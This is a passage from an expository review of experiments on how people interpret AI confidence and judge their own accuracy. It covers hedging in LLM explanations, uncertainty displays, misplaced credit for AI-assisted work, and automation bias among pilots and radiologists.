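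For the two multiple-choice models, people's calibration error came mainly from overconfidence. The researchers' choice of harder questions may have contributed, but it can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which got 50% of the selected questions right and 51% of the whole exam. The selection matters more for GPT-4o mini, which got 63% of the selected trivia questions right but 85% of the larger sample they came from.

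GPT-4o mini's token probabilities were too low, while at least half of people's calibration error came from overconfidence. These opposite errors happened to produce similar ECE values, so the small calibration gap of 0.024 does not mean that people read the model's confidence accurately.

Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why explanations sound more confident than the token probabilities warrant. One is that developers train chatbots on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed ones. The other is that once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports it. The second idea fits the finding that models are more confident in answers presented as their own, but neither experiment tested it directly.

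### Certainty and length

In the second experiment, the researchers had each model write nine explanations for every answer, combining three levels of certainty with three lengths. The explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest gave only the answer and the certainty phrase, in about nine words. Participants saw a mixture of styles, and the style of each explanation didn't depend on the model's actual confidence.

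The certainty phrase strongly affected people's confidence in all three models' answers, which was lowest when an answer began "I am not sure" and highest when it began "I am sure". GPT-3.5 could also give reasons for doubt when asked. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and the right answer was their velocity. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to explain why it was unsure of this, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Giving reasons for a hedge therefore does not necessarily make it better founded.

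People were also more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in bare answers. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC on this was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers, and a statistical test moderately supported there being no real difference. Both values are low partly because the certainty phrases were unrelated to the model's confidence, which added noise to the judgments of anyone who relied on them. Even so, the AUC should have been higher with long explanations than with nine-word bare answers if the explanations had contained useful evidence that people could recognise.

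### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model said "I am sure" only when its own confidence was high. They didn't run a new experiment. Instead, they took the ratings they already had and kept only those where the phrase happened to fit the model's confidence $p$, using two thresholds:

$$\text{phrase}=\begin{cases}\text{"not sure"} & p\le\theta_1\\ \text{"somewhat sure"} & \theta_1<p\le\theta_2\\ \text{"sure"} & p>\theta_2\end{cases}$$

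For GPT-3.5, the thresholds were 0.65 and 0.75. The matched wording reduced the calibration gap from 0.160 to 0.046 and the discrimination gap from 0.162 to 0.057. For PaLM 2, it removed about half of the calibration gap and a third of the discrimination gap. For GPT-4o mini, people's calibration error fell below the model's, and the discrimination gap halved. Another 81 people read multiple-choice explanations that the models had rewritten in more varied language, and the results were similar.

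These improvements are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the same ratings they used to measure the improvements. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, people's ECE was 0.203 and their AUC was 0.649. Both are still better than with default explanations, but the improvement is roughly half as large. No participant used a chatbot whose wording was reliable throughout. People who did might learn to pay more attention to its hedges, or might stop noticing them.

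Still, the comparison shows how much of the gap comes from the model's wording, because that part disappears when the phrases match the model's confidence. The rest has other causes. For example, three phrases cannot carry as much information as a percentage, and different people may interpret the same phrase differently. Length is another likely cause, because the researchers ignored it when they selected the matched ratings.

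A calculation with the thousand answers shows how much length alone could matter. Suppose the model says "I am sure" for its 700 answers at 90% and "I am somewhat sure" for its 300 at 60%, and that in each group half of the right answers and half of the wrong answers are long. A user who goes only by the phrase has an AUC of about 0.70, the same as the model. Another user gives "I am sure" answers 95% if they are long and 80% if they are short, and gives "I am somewhat sure" answers 85% if they are long and 70% if they are short. This user's AUC is only 0.60, because the user rates a long "somewhat sure" answer above a short "sure" one, even though the model's phrases still separate the two groups perfectly.

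Better beliefs also did not produce better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose their own answer after reading the model's explanation, and 82% of the time they chose the model's answer. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Matching the wording made no difference to their accuracy. These participants could recognise a doubtful answer but had no better one, and the experiment did not let them look anything up. The result is therefore weak evidence about people who have relevant knowledge or can check.

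### How people interpret hedges

Steyvers and colleagues asked people for probabilities, whereas Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *REL-A.I.*, measured whether people act on the wording. In their trivia game, participants saw a question and only the beginning of a chatbot's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...". They chose either to rely on the hidden answer or to look it up later. They won points for relying on a right answer, lost points for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking it up. Because the answer was hidden, participants had almost nothing but the wording to go on, so it probably affected them more than it would in ordinary use.

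Zhou and colleagues found that users interpret the same phrase differently depending on how confident the chatbot sounds elsewhere. In one experiment, two chatbots used the same moderately confident phrases, such as "I believe it's". One also used phrases of strong certainty, and the other also used phrases of doubt. People relied on the moderate phrases less when the more confident chatbot used them. So if an engineer finds that users take "I believe it's" to mean 70% likely to be right, they may no longer do so once the model says "I'm certain" more or less often.

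Adding a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by only 1.7% on average. Zhou and colleagues emphasise a 30% difference, but that figure compares people who saw the chatbot that greeted them as more competent with people who saw it as less competent. This is a correlation, and people may have rated the chatbot as competent because they had already decided to rely on it.

The meaning of a hedge also depends on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) prompted three models to answer exam questions with expressions of certainty or doubt in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. In Japanese, where speakers commonly hedge as a matter of style, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions were weak ones such as "I think", compared with about 4% in English.

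Three groups of 45 bilingual people then played a version of the trivia game in English and in either French, German or Japanese. Participants relied more on Japanese expressions than on English ones at every level of strength, including hedges. If Japanese readers treat "I think" as politeness, a model that hedges more in Japanese doesn't necessarily make them more careful. However, different annotators sorted each language's phrases into weak, moderate and strong, and they agreed only moderately, so a "weak" Japanese phrase may be a little stronger than a "weak" English one.

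The title of the study claims over-reliance, but the evidence for that is less direct. Rathi and colleagues multiplied the share of strong phrases that people relied on by the share of strongly worded answers that the model got wrong:

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on strong phrases | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
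| Product for GPT-4o | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |
| Product for Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 34% | 48% | 55% |

Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of how often someone would rely on a wrong answer, but nobody in the experiment saw an answer. The rates also come from different questions, since the models answered exam questions and the people played a geography quiz.

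Whether 66% reliance is too much depends on how often the model's strongly worded answers are right, which users cannot tell from the wording alone. If a right answer wins as many points as a wrong one loses, relying on an answer raises the expected score whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers were right 89% of the time, so someone who accepted only 66% of them would be under-relying. The small Llama model's strongly worded German answers were wrong 77% of the time, so accepting 62% of them would be serious over-reliance.

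Rathi and colleagues report that models rarely say how certain they are unless prompted to, and that people rely on plain statements such as "The answer is..." even more than on statements of strong certainty. Readers can therefore take an answer as confident even when it contains no expression of confidence.

### Marking uncertainty by word, step or answer

A single phrase or percentage also hides differences within an answer, because a paragraph of medical advice may contain one doubtful claim among several sound ones. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detailed warnings help. They had 192 people answer eight difficult yes/no medical questions with responses from GPT-4o mini, four of them right and four wrong. Participants could follow links in the responses or search the web before deciding. The researchers assigned 48 people to each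 of four displays:

- no information about uncertainty
- one uncertainty score for the whole response
- a diagram of the arguments for and against the main claim, with a score for each
- the response with uncertain words highlighted in red

| | None | Whole response | Arguments | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Agreed when the AI was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
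| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | not clearly different | 24.7% | not clearly different |
| Final answer right | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

With the word-level display, people followed the AI more often but didn't get better at choosing when to follow it. Agreement rose by about six points whether the AI was right or wrong, so the difference between the two rates stayed at 31 points, the same as with no display.

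One possible reason is that token probabilities measure how predictable each word is, and a false statement can consist entirely of predictable words. A page with only a few red words may look as if someone has checked the rest. Some participants found the highlighting useful for deciding what to check, but opinions of it were more divided than opinions of the other displays.

The diagram of arguments had no effect on agreement, but people who saw it checked less. They searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people who saw no uncertainty information, and they were less likely to click on links. Villavicencio and colleagues report inconsistent click rates for this group, so the direction of the click result is more reliable than its size. People who saw the diagram checked less even though they were less confident in their own answers, at 3.96 on a five-point scale compared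 with 4.25.

People who checked less were about as accurate as the others, at 64.6% compared with 65.7%. Checking less could still be harmful elsewhere, since checking reduced errors most in the thousand-answer example. Here, the questions were hard enough that checking often failed. One participant reported verifying answers carefully and being very confident in them, yet got only half right. The diagram may also have made checking more selective, because people who saw it searched on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong but only 16% of those it got right.

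The study can't establish that the level of detail caused these differences. The scores for the whole response and for the arguments came from percentages that the model stated, while the highlighting came from token probabilities. The diagram also gave people arguments that the other groups did not see, and one participant who used it said there was no need to check because the AI had summarised all the key information. Villavicencio and colleagues chose different methods because developers produce uncertainty differently at each level. That makes the displays realistic, but it leaves open whether people checked less because they understood the uncertainty better or because they had more to read.

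## Experiments on misjudging oneself: self-confidence and misplaced credit

The participant in the medical experiment who felt very confident but got only half the answers right had misjudged their own work. The displays could not have corrected this because they all described the AI's uncertainty. But when a person and an AI disagree, the person has to weigh the AI's confidence against their own, and the comparison is unreliable if either is inaccurate.

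The earlier example of 1,000 yes/no questions shows how much misjudging one's own accuracy can reduce the number of correct answers. The user in that example did best by switching to the model's answer when its score was 90% but not when it was 60%. Suppose three users read the model's scores correctly and always choose whichever answer has the higher confidence, their own or the model's. Each would get 810 right without the model, but they differ in how sure they are of their own answers.

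| Confidence in own answers | What the user does on disagreements | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 81% (accurate) | Switches only when the score is 90% | 850 |
| 95% | Never switches | 810 |
| 55% | Always switches | 810 |

The overconfident and underconfident users lose the whole benefit of the advice, although the model is calibrated and they understand its scores. (Siding with the more confident party is also only a rule of thumb. As the doctor with four kinds of patient showed, two calibrated confidences can combine in ways that no such rule captures.)

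### Correcting people's confidence in themselves

*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether better-calibrated self-confidence improves people's use of an AI. Participants saw eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and marital status, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI gave 10 of its 20 answers an average confidence of 60% and got 6 of them right. It gave the other 10 an average of 90% and got 9 right, so its confidence scores were calibrated on these questions.

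In the first of three studies, 94 people answered, stated their confidence, saw the AI's answer and made a final decision. Those whose self-confidence had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) made more mistakes both when the AI was right (a correlation of 0.40) and when it was wrong (0.34). Ma and colleagues call these mistakes under-reliance and over-reliance, but both measures just count wrong final answers, as the traditional measure of appropriate reliance does. People who are bad at the task will tend to make more of both mistakes and to have worse-calibrated confidence, so the correlations don't show that poor self-knowledge causes poor reliance.

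Ma and colleagues also sorted the disagreements by whether the person's confidence had suited their first answer, meaning high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. Final decisions were wrong more often when their confidence had not suited it. This follows almost automatically if people keep the answers they feel sure of and abandon the ones they doubt, because they then keep confident wrong answers and give up hesitant right ones. The result is still useful because it confirms that people act on their self-confidence.

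The second study compared three ways of improving the calibration of people's self-confidence. Its 241 participants worked without AI. One group had to say why their answer might be wrong before stating their confidence. Another could bet up to ten coins on each answer. The third practised on 20 extra questions and learned after each one whether they had been right and whether their confidence had suited the result. They then saw a chart of their confidence against their accuracy. Arguing against oneself and practising with feedback both lowered ECE compared with a control group, but betting did not. The control group, whose confidence was the worst calibrated, rated their confidence as more appropriate than the two improved groups rated theirs. Designers therefore can't expect users to notice that their self-confidence needs correcting.

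In the third study, 57 people practised with feedback before working with the AI, and 60 started without it.

| Measure | People who had practised with feedback |
|---|---|
| ECE of self-confidence | Lower |
| Siding with the more confident party in disagreements | More often |
| Switching to the AI's answer in disagreements | No clear difference |
| Under-reliance | Lower |
| Over-reliance | No clear difference |
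| Accuracy in disagreements | No clear difference |
| Accuracy before advice | Higher |
| Accuracy after advice | Higher |

People seem to have learned the task from the feedback, as well as their own limits. Those who had practised answered 78% of questions correctly before seeing any advice, more than the AI's 75%, and the advice did not clearly improve their accuracy. People with better first answers have fewer wrong answers to stick with when the AI is right, so their under-reliance falls even if they handle disagreements as before. Accuracy on questions where the person and the AI disagree depends less on the quality of first answers, and it did not clearly improve.

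The same doubt applies to the lower ECE. If someone stays 85% confident while their accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, their calibration error falls by about half. The study is good evidence that practice with feedback leads to better decisions, but weaker evidence that better-calibrated self-confidence leads to better reliance.

Ma and colleagues offer several reasons why over-reliance did not fall. One is that people who side with the more confident party go wrong when the AI's confidence is misleading. People who had practised made fewer errors when the AI was confident and right or unsure and wrong, but more when it was confident and wrong or unsure and right. Even a calibrated AI produces such misleading cases, so siding with the more confident party helps on average but still causes some errors. Here there were seven in 20: six right answers with low confidence and one wrong answer with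 high confidence.

A simpler explanation is that a modest improvement would have been hard to detect. Each person saw only five wrong answers from the AI, so a single decision changed that person's over-reliance rate by 20 percentage points.

### People who overrate their score

*Knowing About Knowing* mainly found that people who overestimate their own performance rely too little on AI advice. It tested whether the *Dunning-Kruger effect*, the tendency of people who do badly at a task to overestimate how well they did, would make people ignore good advice. In the study, 249 people answered multiple-choice logic questions with advice from an AI that was right two-thirds of the time. After six questions, they estimated how many they had got right.

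| | Underrated their score | Rated it accurately | Overrated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched when they disagreed with the AI | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Took right advice after a wrong first answer (RAIR) | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice (RSR) | 67% | 41% | 27% |
| Final answers right | 72% | 61% | 45% |

People who overrated their score did take less advice. But the researchers grouped people by comparing their estimates with their final scores on the same six questions, and those scores depended on how they had used the advice. Suppose two people both expect to get four right. One accepts two correct suggestions and gets four, while the other rejects them and gets two. Only the second person counts as overrating themselves, though both made the same estimate. Rejecting good advice can therefore cause an overestimate as well as result from one.

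Stubbornness alone doesn't explain the low RSR either. People who trust themselves too much should keep their right answers when the AI is wrong, but this group did so least often. Each person's RSR is based on very few cases, since only about two of the six suggestions were wrong. Still, the pattern suggests that many people in this group found the questions hard.

Some participants then took a four-question tutorial that gave the right answers and explained why their wrong choices were wrong. Among the 87 who had misjudged their first score, the average misjudgement fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. People who had overrated themselves used advice somewhat better on the next six questions, but the improvement did not meet the study's strict threshold for significance. Among those who had underrated themselves, final accuracy fell from 73% to 55%. The researchers suggest that learning how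 well they had done made these people feel superior to the AI.

Chance may explain much of this. A person is more likely to be in the underrating group after a lucky set of questions and in the overrating group after an unlucky one, so both groups would tend to move back towards the average without any tutorial. On the second set of questions, people who had taken the tutorial did not clearly differ overall from those who had not. The tutorial may have helped some people and harmed others, as the researchers believe, or it may have had little effect on either group.

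### Confidence that spreads from the AI to the user

An AI's stated confidence may change users' confidence in themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people make the same kind of income predictions in three rounds of 40 questions: alone, then with an AI, then alone again. The AI was right on 80% of its questions, and its stated confidence averaged 80.4%. People working alone were right on about 64%.

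Between the first round and the second, people's average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's average. It remained closer than in the first round during the third, when people no longer had the AI, although the effect had weakened. Accuracy stayed the same throughout. Li and colleagues gave half of the participants feedback on every answer, and those participants' confidence moved less. By the third round, the gap between their confidence and the AI's was no longer clearly different from the gap at the start.

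Whether moving towards the AI's confidence helps or harms someone depends on their own confidence and accuracy. A person who is right 64% of the time but 72% confident is overconfident by eight points. If their confidence moves halfway towards the AI's 80%, it reaches 76% and the error grows to 12 points. In the second round, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence was an improvement for them.

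Among the 201 people, those whose confidence was closer to the AI's had a higher ECE, with a correlation of 0.80 after adjusting for accuracy. This correlation is largely arithmetic, because if accuracy is fixed and a person is already overconfident, any rise in confidence makes their calibration worse. The more informative finding is that people's confidence changed without a change in their accuracy.

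It is less certain that the AI's confidence caused the change in people's self-confidence. Everyone saw the same AI, and no group did all three rounds without one. People might have grown more confident because the task was becoming familiar. Li and colleagues point out that some people who started above the AI's confidence level became less confident, but unusually high ratings often move towards the middle anyway. A stronger test would give people equally accurate AIs that state different levels of confidence, and check whether people's self-confidence shifts to match. Still, the explanation is plausible, since earlier studies of people working in pairs found that partners' confidence converges.

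Such a shift can be reasonable. An AI that is 80% sure on average suggests to people that the questions are fairly easy, and someone with no feedback has little else to go on. But the questions are easier for the AI than for them, so its confidence misleads them even though it is well calibrated.

For a third of the participants, the AI was an adviser. For another third it was an equal partner, and the computer automatically chose the answer of whichever side was more confident. The rest only watched the AI decide. Among those with an adviser, a higher ECE was correlated with more under-reliance (0.34), less over-reliance (−0.23) and slightly lower final accuracy (−0.22). Among those with an equal partner, the correlation with final accuracy was stronger, at −0.43. As in the first study by Ma and colleagues, differences in ability could explain some of these correlations. In principle, though,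 misjudged self-confidence can still harm the partnership, because the computer's rule depends on the two confidences differing for good reasons. If the user's confidence drifts to match the AI's, the rule will pick the wrong side more often.

People with an adviser also rated their confidence in their final answers. On average, it was 3.0 points from the AI's confidence, while their confidence in their first answers was 7.9 points away. This closer match may have been appropriate, because their final answers agreed with the AI's in 88% of cases and so should have been right nearly as often. That confidence becomes a problem if people carry it over to work they do alone.

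### The LLM fallacy

*The LLM Fallacy* (Kim, Yu and Yi, 2026) describes one form of this mistake. People commit the *LLM fallacy* when they take work done with the help of a large language model (LLM) as evidence of what they can do on their own. Someone who gets a chatbot to write a working program may conclude that they can program, and someone who uses it to write fluent German emails may list German on a job application.

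Kim and colleagues propose that three features of chatbots cause the error. Users can't see how the model produces its answer, the answer reads like the work of a skilled person, and it arrives at once. Because the user and the model take turns refining the result, it becomes unclear who contributed what. The user also does less of the thinking, and so gets fewer chances to discover what they can't do. They then judge their skill by the quality of the product. The outcome is a gap between perceived and actual capability:

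$$\Delta C = C_{\text{perceived}} - C_{\text{actual}}$$

Automation bias requires the user to defer to the AI, and it does harm when the AI is wrong. The LLM fallacy can occur even when every answer is right, so better model calibration would not prevent it. A more accurate model might make it worse, because users would see fewer mistakes that remind them who did the work.

*The LLM Fallacy* is a conceptual paper and reports no experiment. Kim and colleagues describe patterns in programming and hiring as illustrations and say that these are not controlled validation. Their definition also needs a comparison before anyone can test it. People who have never used a chatbot overrate themselves too, so a positive gap proves little by itself. What matters is whether the gap is larger after working with AI than after doing the same work alone:

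$$\text{effect of AI}=\Delta C_{\text{after AI}}-\Delta C_{\text{after working alone}}$$

For each gap, researchers would need to measure both how skilled people think they are and how skilled they actually are. The gap could grow because people think more of themselves, which would be misattribution, or because their skills have faded while their opinion of themselves has stayed the same, which would not.

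Tests of the LLM fallacy also have to separate three errors that are easy to confuse. Suppose a student gets 80 of 100 problems right with an AI and would get 60 right alone. If she thinks that she and the AI got 90 right, she *overrates the joint result*. If she remembers one of the AI's solutions as her own, she *forgets the source*. If she thinks she would get 75 right alone, she *overrates her unaided skill*. The LLM fallacy is the third error, and a person can make either of the other two without it.

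### Overrating the joint result

*AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (Fernandes et al., 2026) reports a clear case of the first error. People who used ChatGPT to solve logic problems from the law-school admission test scored about three points higher than a reference group who had worked without AI, but they overestimated their own scores by about four points.

People were estimating a score they had earned with the AI's help, so overestimating it doesn't show that they took credit for the AI's work. Someone who thinks the AI is almost never wrong would overestimate the score without claiming any credit, and their problem would be poor user calibration. The estimates in *Knowing About Knowing* are ambiguous in the same way, because people there were also judging answers they had given after seeing advice.

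Overrating the joint result can still lead to bad reliance more directly than misplaced credit does. Someone who believes that 90 of 100 answers are right has less reason to check them than someone who knows that 80 are, so the likely harm is over-reliance. People who overrate their own skill are more likely to reject good advice.

### Forgetting where an idea came from

The best evidence on source memory comes from *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered experiment with 184 people. Participants came up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and then wrote a sentence about each idea. At both stages, they alternated between working alone and using a chatbot. In the chatbot conditions they could paste and delete text but not type any, so the words came from the AI.

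About a week later, the same people saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each one they recognised, they said whether the idea and the sentence had come from them alone or with AI support, and how sure they were on a scale from 0 to 100. Fewer than 10% had guessed that the follow-up would test their memory.

| Idea | Sentence | Right about the idea's source | Confidence about the idea's source | Right about the sentence's source |
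|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% | 85.2 | 91.5% |
| AI | Own | 37.7% | 80.0 | 79.0% |
| Own | AI | 64.0% | 80.3 | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 78.9 | 89.2% |

When people had written a sentence about one of the AI's ideas, they usually remembered the idea as their own. They were right about whose idea it was only 37.7% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Their accuracy was 55 points lower than for work they had done entirely alone, but their confidence was only about five points lower. In this condition, they were even slightly more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

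People also made the opposite mistake. When the AI had written the sentence, they credited it with 36% of their own ideas. Averaged over both kinds of sentence, they claimed about four in ten of the AI's ideas and credited the AI with about two in ten of their own. They were biased in their own favour, but there was also a good deal of confusion.

Zindulka and colleagues used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. It estimates that people truly recalled the source of 39% of the ideas and 62% of the sentences that they recognised. When they had to guess, they chose "with AI" 43% of the time for ideas and 60% of the time for sentences. With $s$ for the chance of recalling the source and $\beta$ for the chance of guessing "with AI", the chance of claiming one of the AI's ideas is

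$$(1-s)(1-\beta)=0.61\times0.57\approx0.35,$$

and the chance of disowning one's own idea is $(1-s)\beta$, or about 0.26. By this estimate, most of the errors come from forgetting, and the guessing bias only tilts them towards the self. The model does not capture how closely people's answers about an idea depended on the matching sentence, so these are rough averages.

That dependence suggests another explanation for the worst result. In the follow-up, people saw the sentences but not the original ideas. Someone who recognised a sentence as their own could reasonably infer that the idea was theirs too. This would produce errors in exactly the two mixed conditions, where the idea and the sentence had different sources. If so, many of the errors are mistaken inferences from the text rather than false memories of having had the idea. Either way, the practical result is the same for anyone who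 has to declare months later which parts of a document came from an AI.

Earlier experiments, which Zindulka and colleagues review, found that people make the same error without AI, unknowingly claiming each other's ideas after brainstorming together. The new experiment had no group who worked with a human partner, so it can't establish whether a chatbot makes the confusion worse. Participants also couldn't reread their chats, which people outside the experiment can often do if they want to check whose idea something was.

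### Judging one's share of a text

Source memory concerns single ideas. In *When AI Blurs the Boundaries of Contribution*, Treuillier and Lalanne (2026) instead studied *authorship calibration*, which is how well people know their actual share in a text they wrote with AI. They used *CoAuthor* (2022), a public collection of sessions in which people wrote with suggestions from GPT-3. According to *Ink and Algorithm* (2024), the collection holds 830 creative and 615 argumentative sessions by 63 writers.

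Writers who relied heavily on the AI tended to misjudge their authorship more than those who used it less. Treuillier and Lalanne take this as a sign that AI can make it harder for people to tell what they contributed. But the writers chose how much help to accept, so the heavy users may have differed from the others from the start.

The pattern could also arise without any such effect. Suppose all writers assume they wrote 90% of their text. Those who wrote 90% will look perfectly calibrated and those who wrote 50% will look badly calibrated, although both gave the same answer without thinking. To show that heavy use weakens people's judgement, researchers would have to randomly assign how much help people get and check whether their estimates follow their real share less closely when they get a lot of help.

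What people say about authorship may also differ from what they believe. Kim and colleagues and Zindulka and colleagues both cite work by Draxler and others (2024) on the *AI ghostwriter effect*. People who had an AI write for them felt little ownership of the text, yet did not publicly name the AI as its author. They know who wrote the text, so their failure to credit the AI doesn't show how they rate their own skill.

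### Overrating one's unaided skill

The most direct support for the LLM fallacy predates chatbots. In *People Mistake the Internet's Knowledge for Their Own* (2021), Adrian Ward reports experiments in which people answered general-knowledge questions with or without Google. Those who used Google became more confident in their own ability to remember and process information, and they overestimated how much they would know later without the internet. They were predicting what they could do alone, so this is the error that Kim and colleagues describe.

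A chatbot might produce a stronger or weaker effect than a search engine. As Kim and colleagues emphasise, it does more of the work and leaves fewer traces of where the information came from. But talking to a chatbot also resembles getting help from another person, which might make it easier for users to remember that the answer was not their own. Ward's results make the fallacy credible for language models, but they don't show how large the effect would be.

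In the experiment by Li and colleagues, participants' confidence remained closer to the AI's when they went back to working alone, which for most of them meant being more overconfident. The third of participants who had only watched the AI decide showed no clear difference in this from the others, even though they had no joint success to take credit for. If the AI did raise their confidence, they came to overrate their unaided skill without misattributing anything. To show misplaced credit, a study would therefore need evidence that people had confused the AI's contribution with their own, in addition to inflated self-ratings after AI use.

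### From misplaced credit to bad reliance

The worry about misattribution is that people who take credit for an AI's work will overrate themselves and then reject good advice. These experiments support parts of that sequence, with the best evidence for the last step. In the third study by Ma and colleagues, the researchers assigned people to practise or not, and people sided more often with the more confident party after their self-confidence had improved. Ward's experiments support the step from using a tool to overrating oneself, but only for internet search.

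None of these experiments followed the same people from misattribution to later reliance. Zindulka and colleagues tested people's memory but did not ask how skilled they thought they were or offer them new advice. Treuillier and Lalanne compared people's sense of authorship with their use of AI in the same set of sessions, so heavy use may have come before the misjudgement. The claim that misattribution later makes people reject good advice is therefore an inference, though each step looks reasonable.

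Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Someone who mistakes the AI's ideas for their own might become like the user who is 95% sure of every answer and never switches. But people in the memory experiment also credited the AI with many of their own ideas, and someone who does that often could become like the user who is only 55% sure and always switches. Zindulka and colleagues also suggest that people who mistake an AI's text for their own may consider it more reliable than it is, which would be a delayed form of over-reliance. Or they may discover an error in it and think less of their own expertise.

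To test directly whether misplaced credit causes under-reliance, researchers could have everyone do the same work with an AI, then remind a random half which parts the AI contributed. They would ask all participants how well they could do alone, test them alone, and then give them advice on new questions. If misplaced credit causes under-reliance, the reminded group should rate their own skill lower and accept more of the correct advice. If the reminder corrects their memory but changes neither their self-ratings nor their use of advice, misplaced credit would still matter to teachers, employers and publishers, but it would not explain why people rely on AI badly.

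## Professionals and systems in use

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online volunteers. Professionals know their task better and can often check an AI's answer against other evidence, such as an X-ray or a cockpit instrument, so wrong advice might mislead them less. Research on this question grew out of a simulated flight task, although its first participants were students.

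### The flight simulator

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computer that monitored their instruments and recommended actions with people who did not. Skitka's report for NASA describes an experiment of the same design in detail. Eighty students each flew eight trials of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed marked points on a map or when a gauge entered a red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

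The trials contained 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid knew that it could make both kinds of mistake, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | – |
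| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The errors of commission are strong evidence of automation bias, because a glance at the gauges or the map would have exposed each wrong instruction. Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six.

In the NASA report, students did better without the aid only on the events where it failed, although Skitka, Mosier and Burdick summarise the result as better performance without the aid. With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 faulty ones. If they had behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would have begun to do net harm once it was wrong on about a fifth of the events. This is a rough estimate, because a worse aid would probably have taught them to check more. Aviation Today (2000)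 treated the study as grounds for alarm about cockpit design. The students' total scores do not support that alarm, though it is fair if one missed warning can bring down an aircraft.

The aid displayed no confidence, so its calibration was undefined. It presented right and wrong instructions in the same way, so the students had no hint about which to check. On average they underestimated the aid's reliability, so their errors did not come from overrating it. Students who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors of commission (a correlation of 0.66).

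In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 students flew alone and 48 pairs flew as pilot and co-pilot, with both members responsible for watching the instruments. The pairs made about as many errors as the students who flew alone.

Mosier and colleagues tested professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. Holding the pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly affect it, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this pattern only after the experiment, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Still, the pattern fits the finding that students made more errors when they felt the aid had relieved them of responsibility.

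### Wrong suggestions to doctors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious the images looked. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which served as practice, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion |
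|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. All three groups also misrated about one in five mammograms that came with a correct suggestion, so they under-relied on the suggestions too. Accepting every suggestion would have given the correct rating for 28 of the 40 mammograms, or 70%. By the rates in the table, the inexperienced radiologists got about 62% right and the very experienced about 71%.

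The drop in accuracy after wrong suggestions overstates the harm they did. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged not comparing these ratings with ratings made without the AI. Radiologists would have misjudged some of the 12 mammograms anyway, and correct suggestions probably raised their accuracy on the others. The practice round also made user calibration worse by giving radiologists a false idea of the AI. After ten correct suggestions out of ten, someone with no prior opinion could reasonably put its accuracy above 90%, when it was about to fall to 70%.

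The study did not use a real model, so there was no model calibration to measure. In an article by the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output as a safeguard. That could help if wrong suggestions tended to have lower probabilities, but a wrong suggestion with a high probability would still look like good advice.

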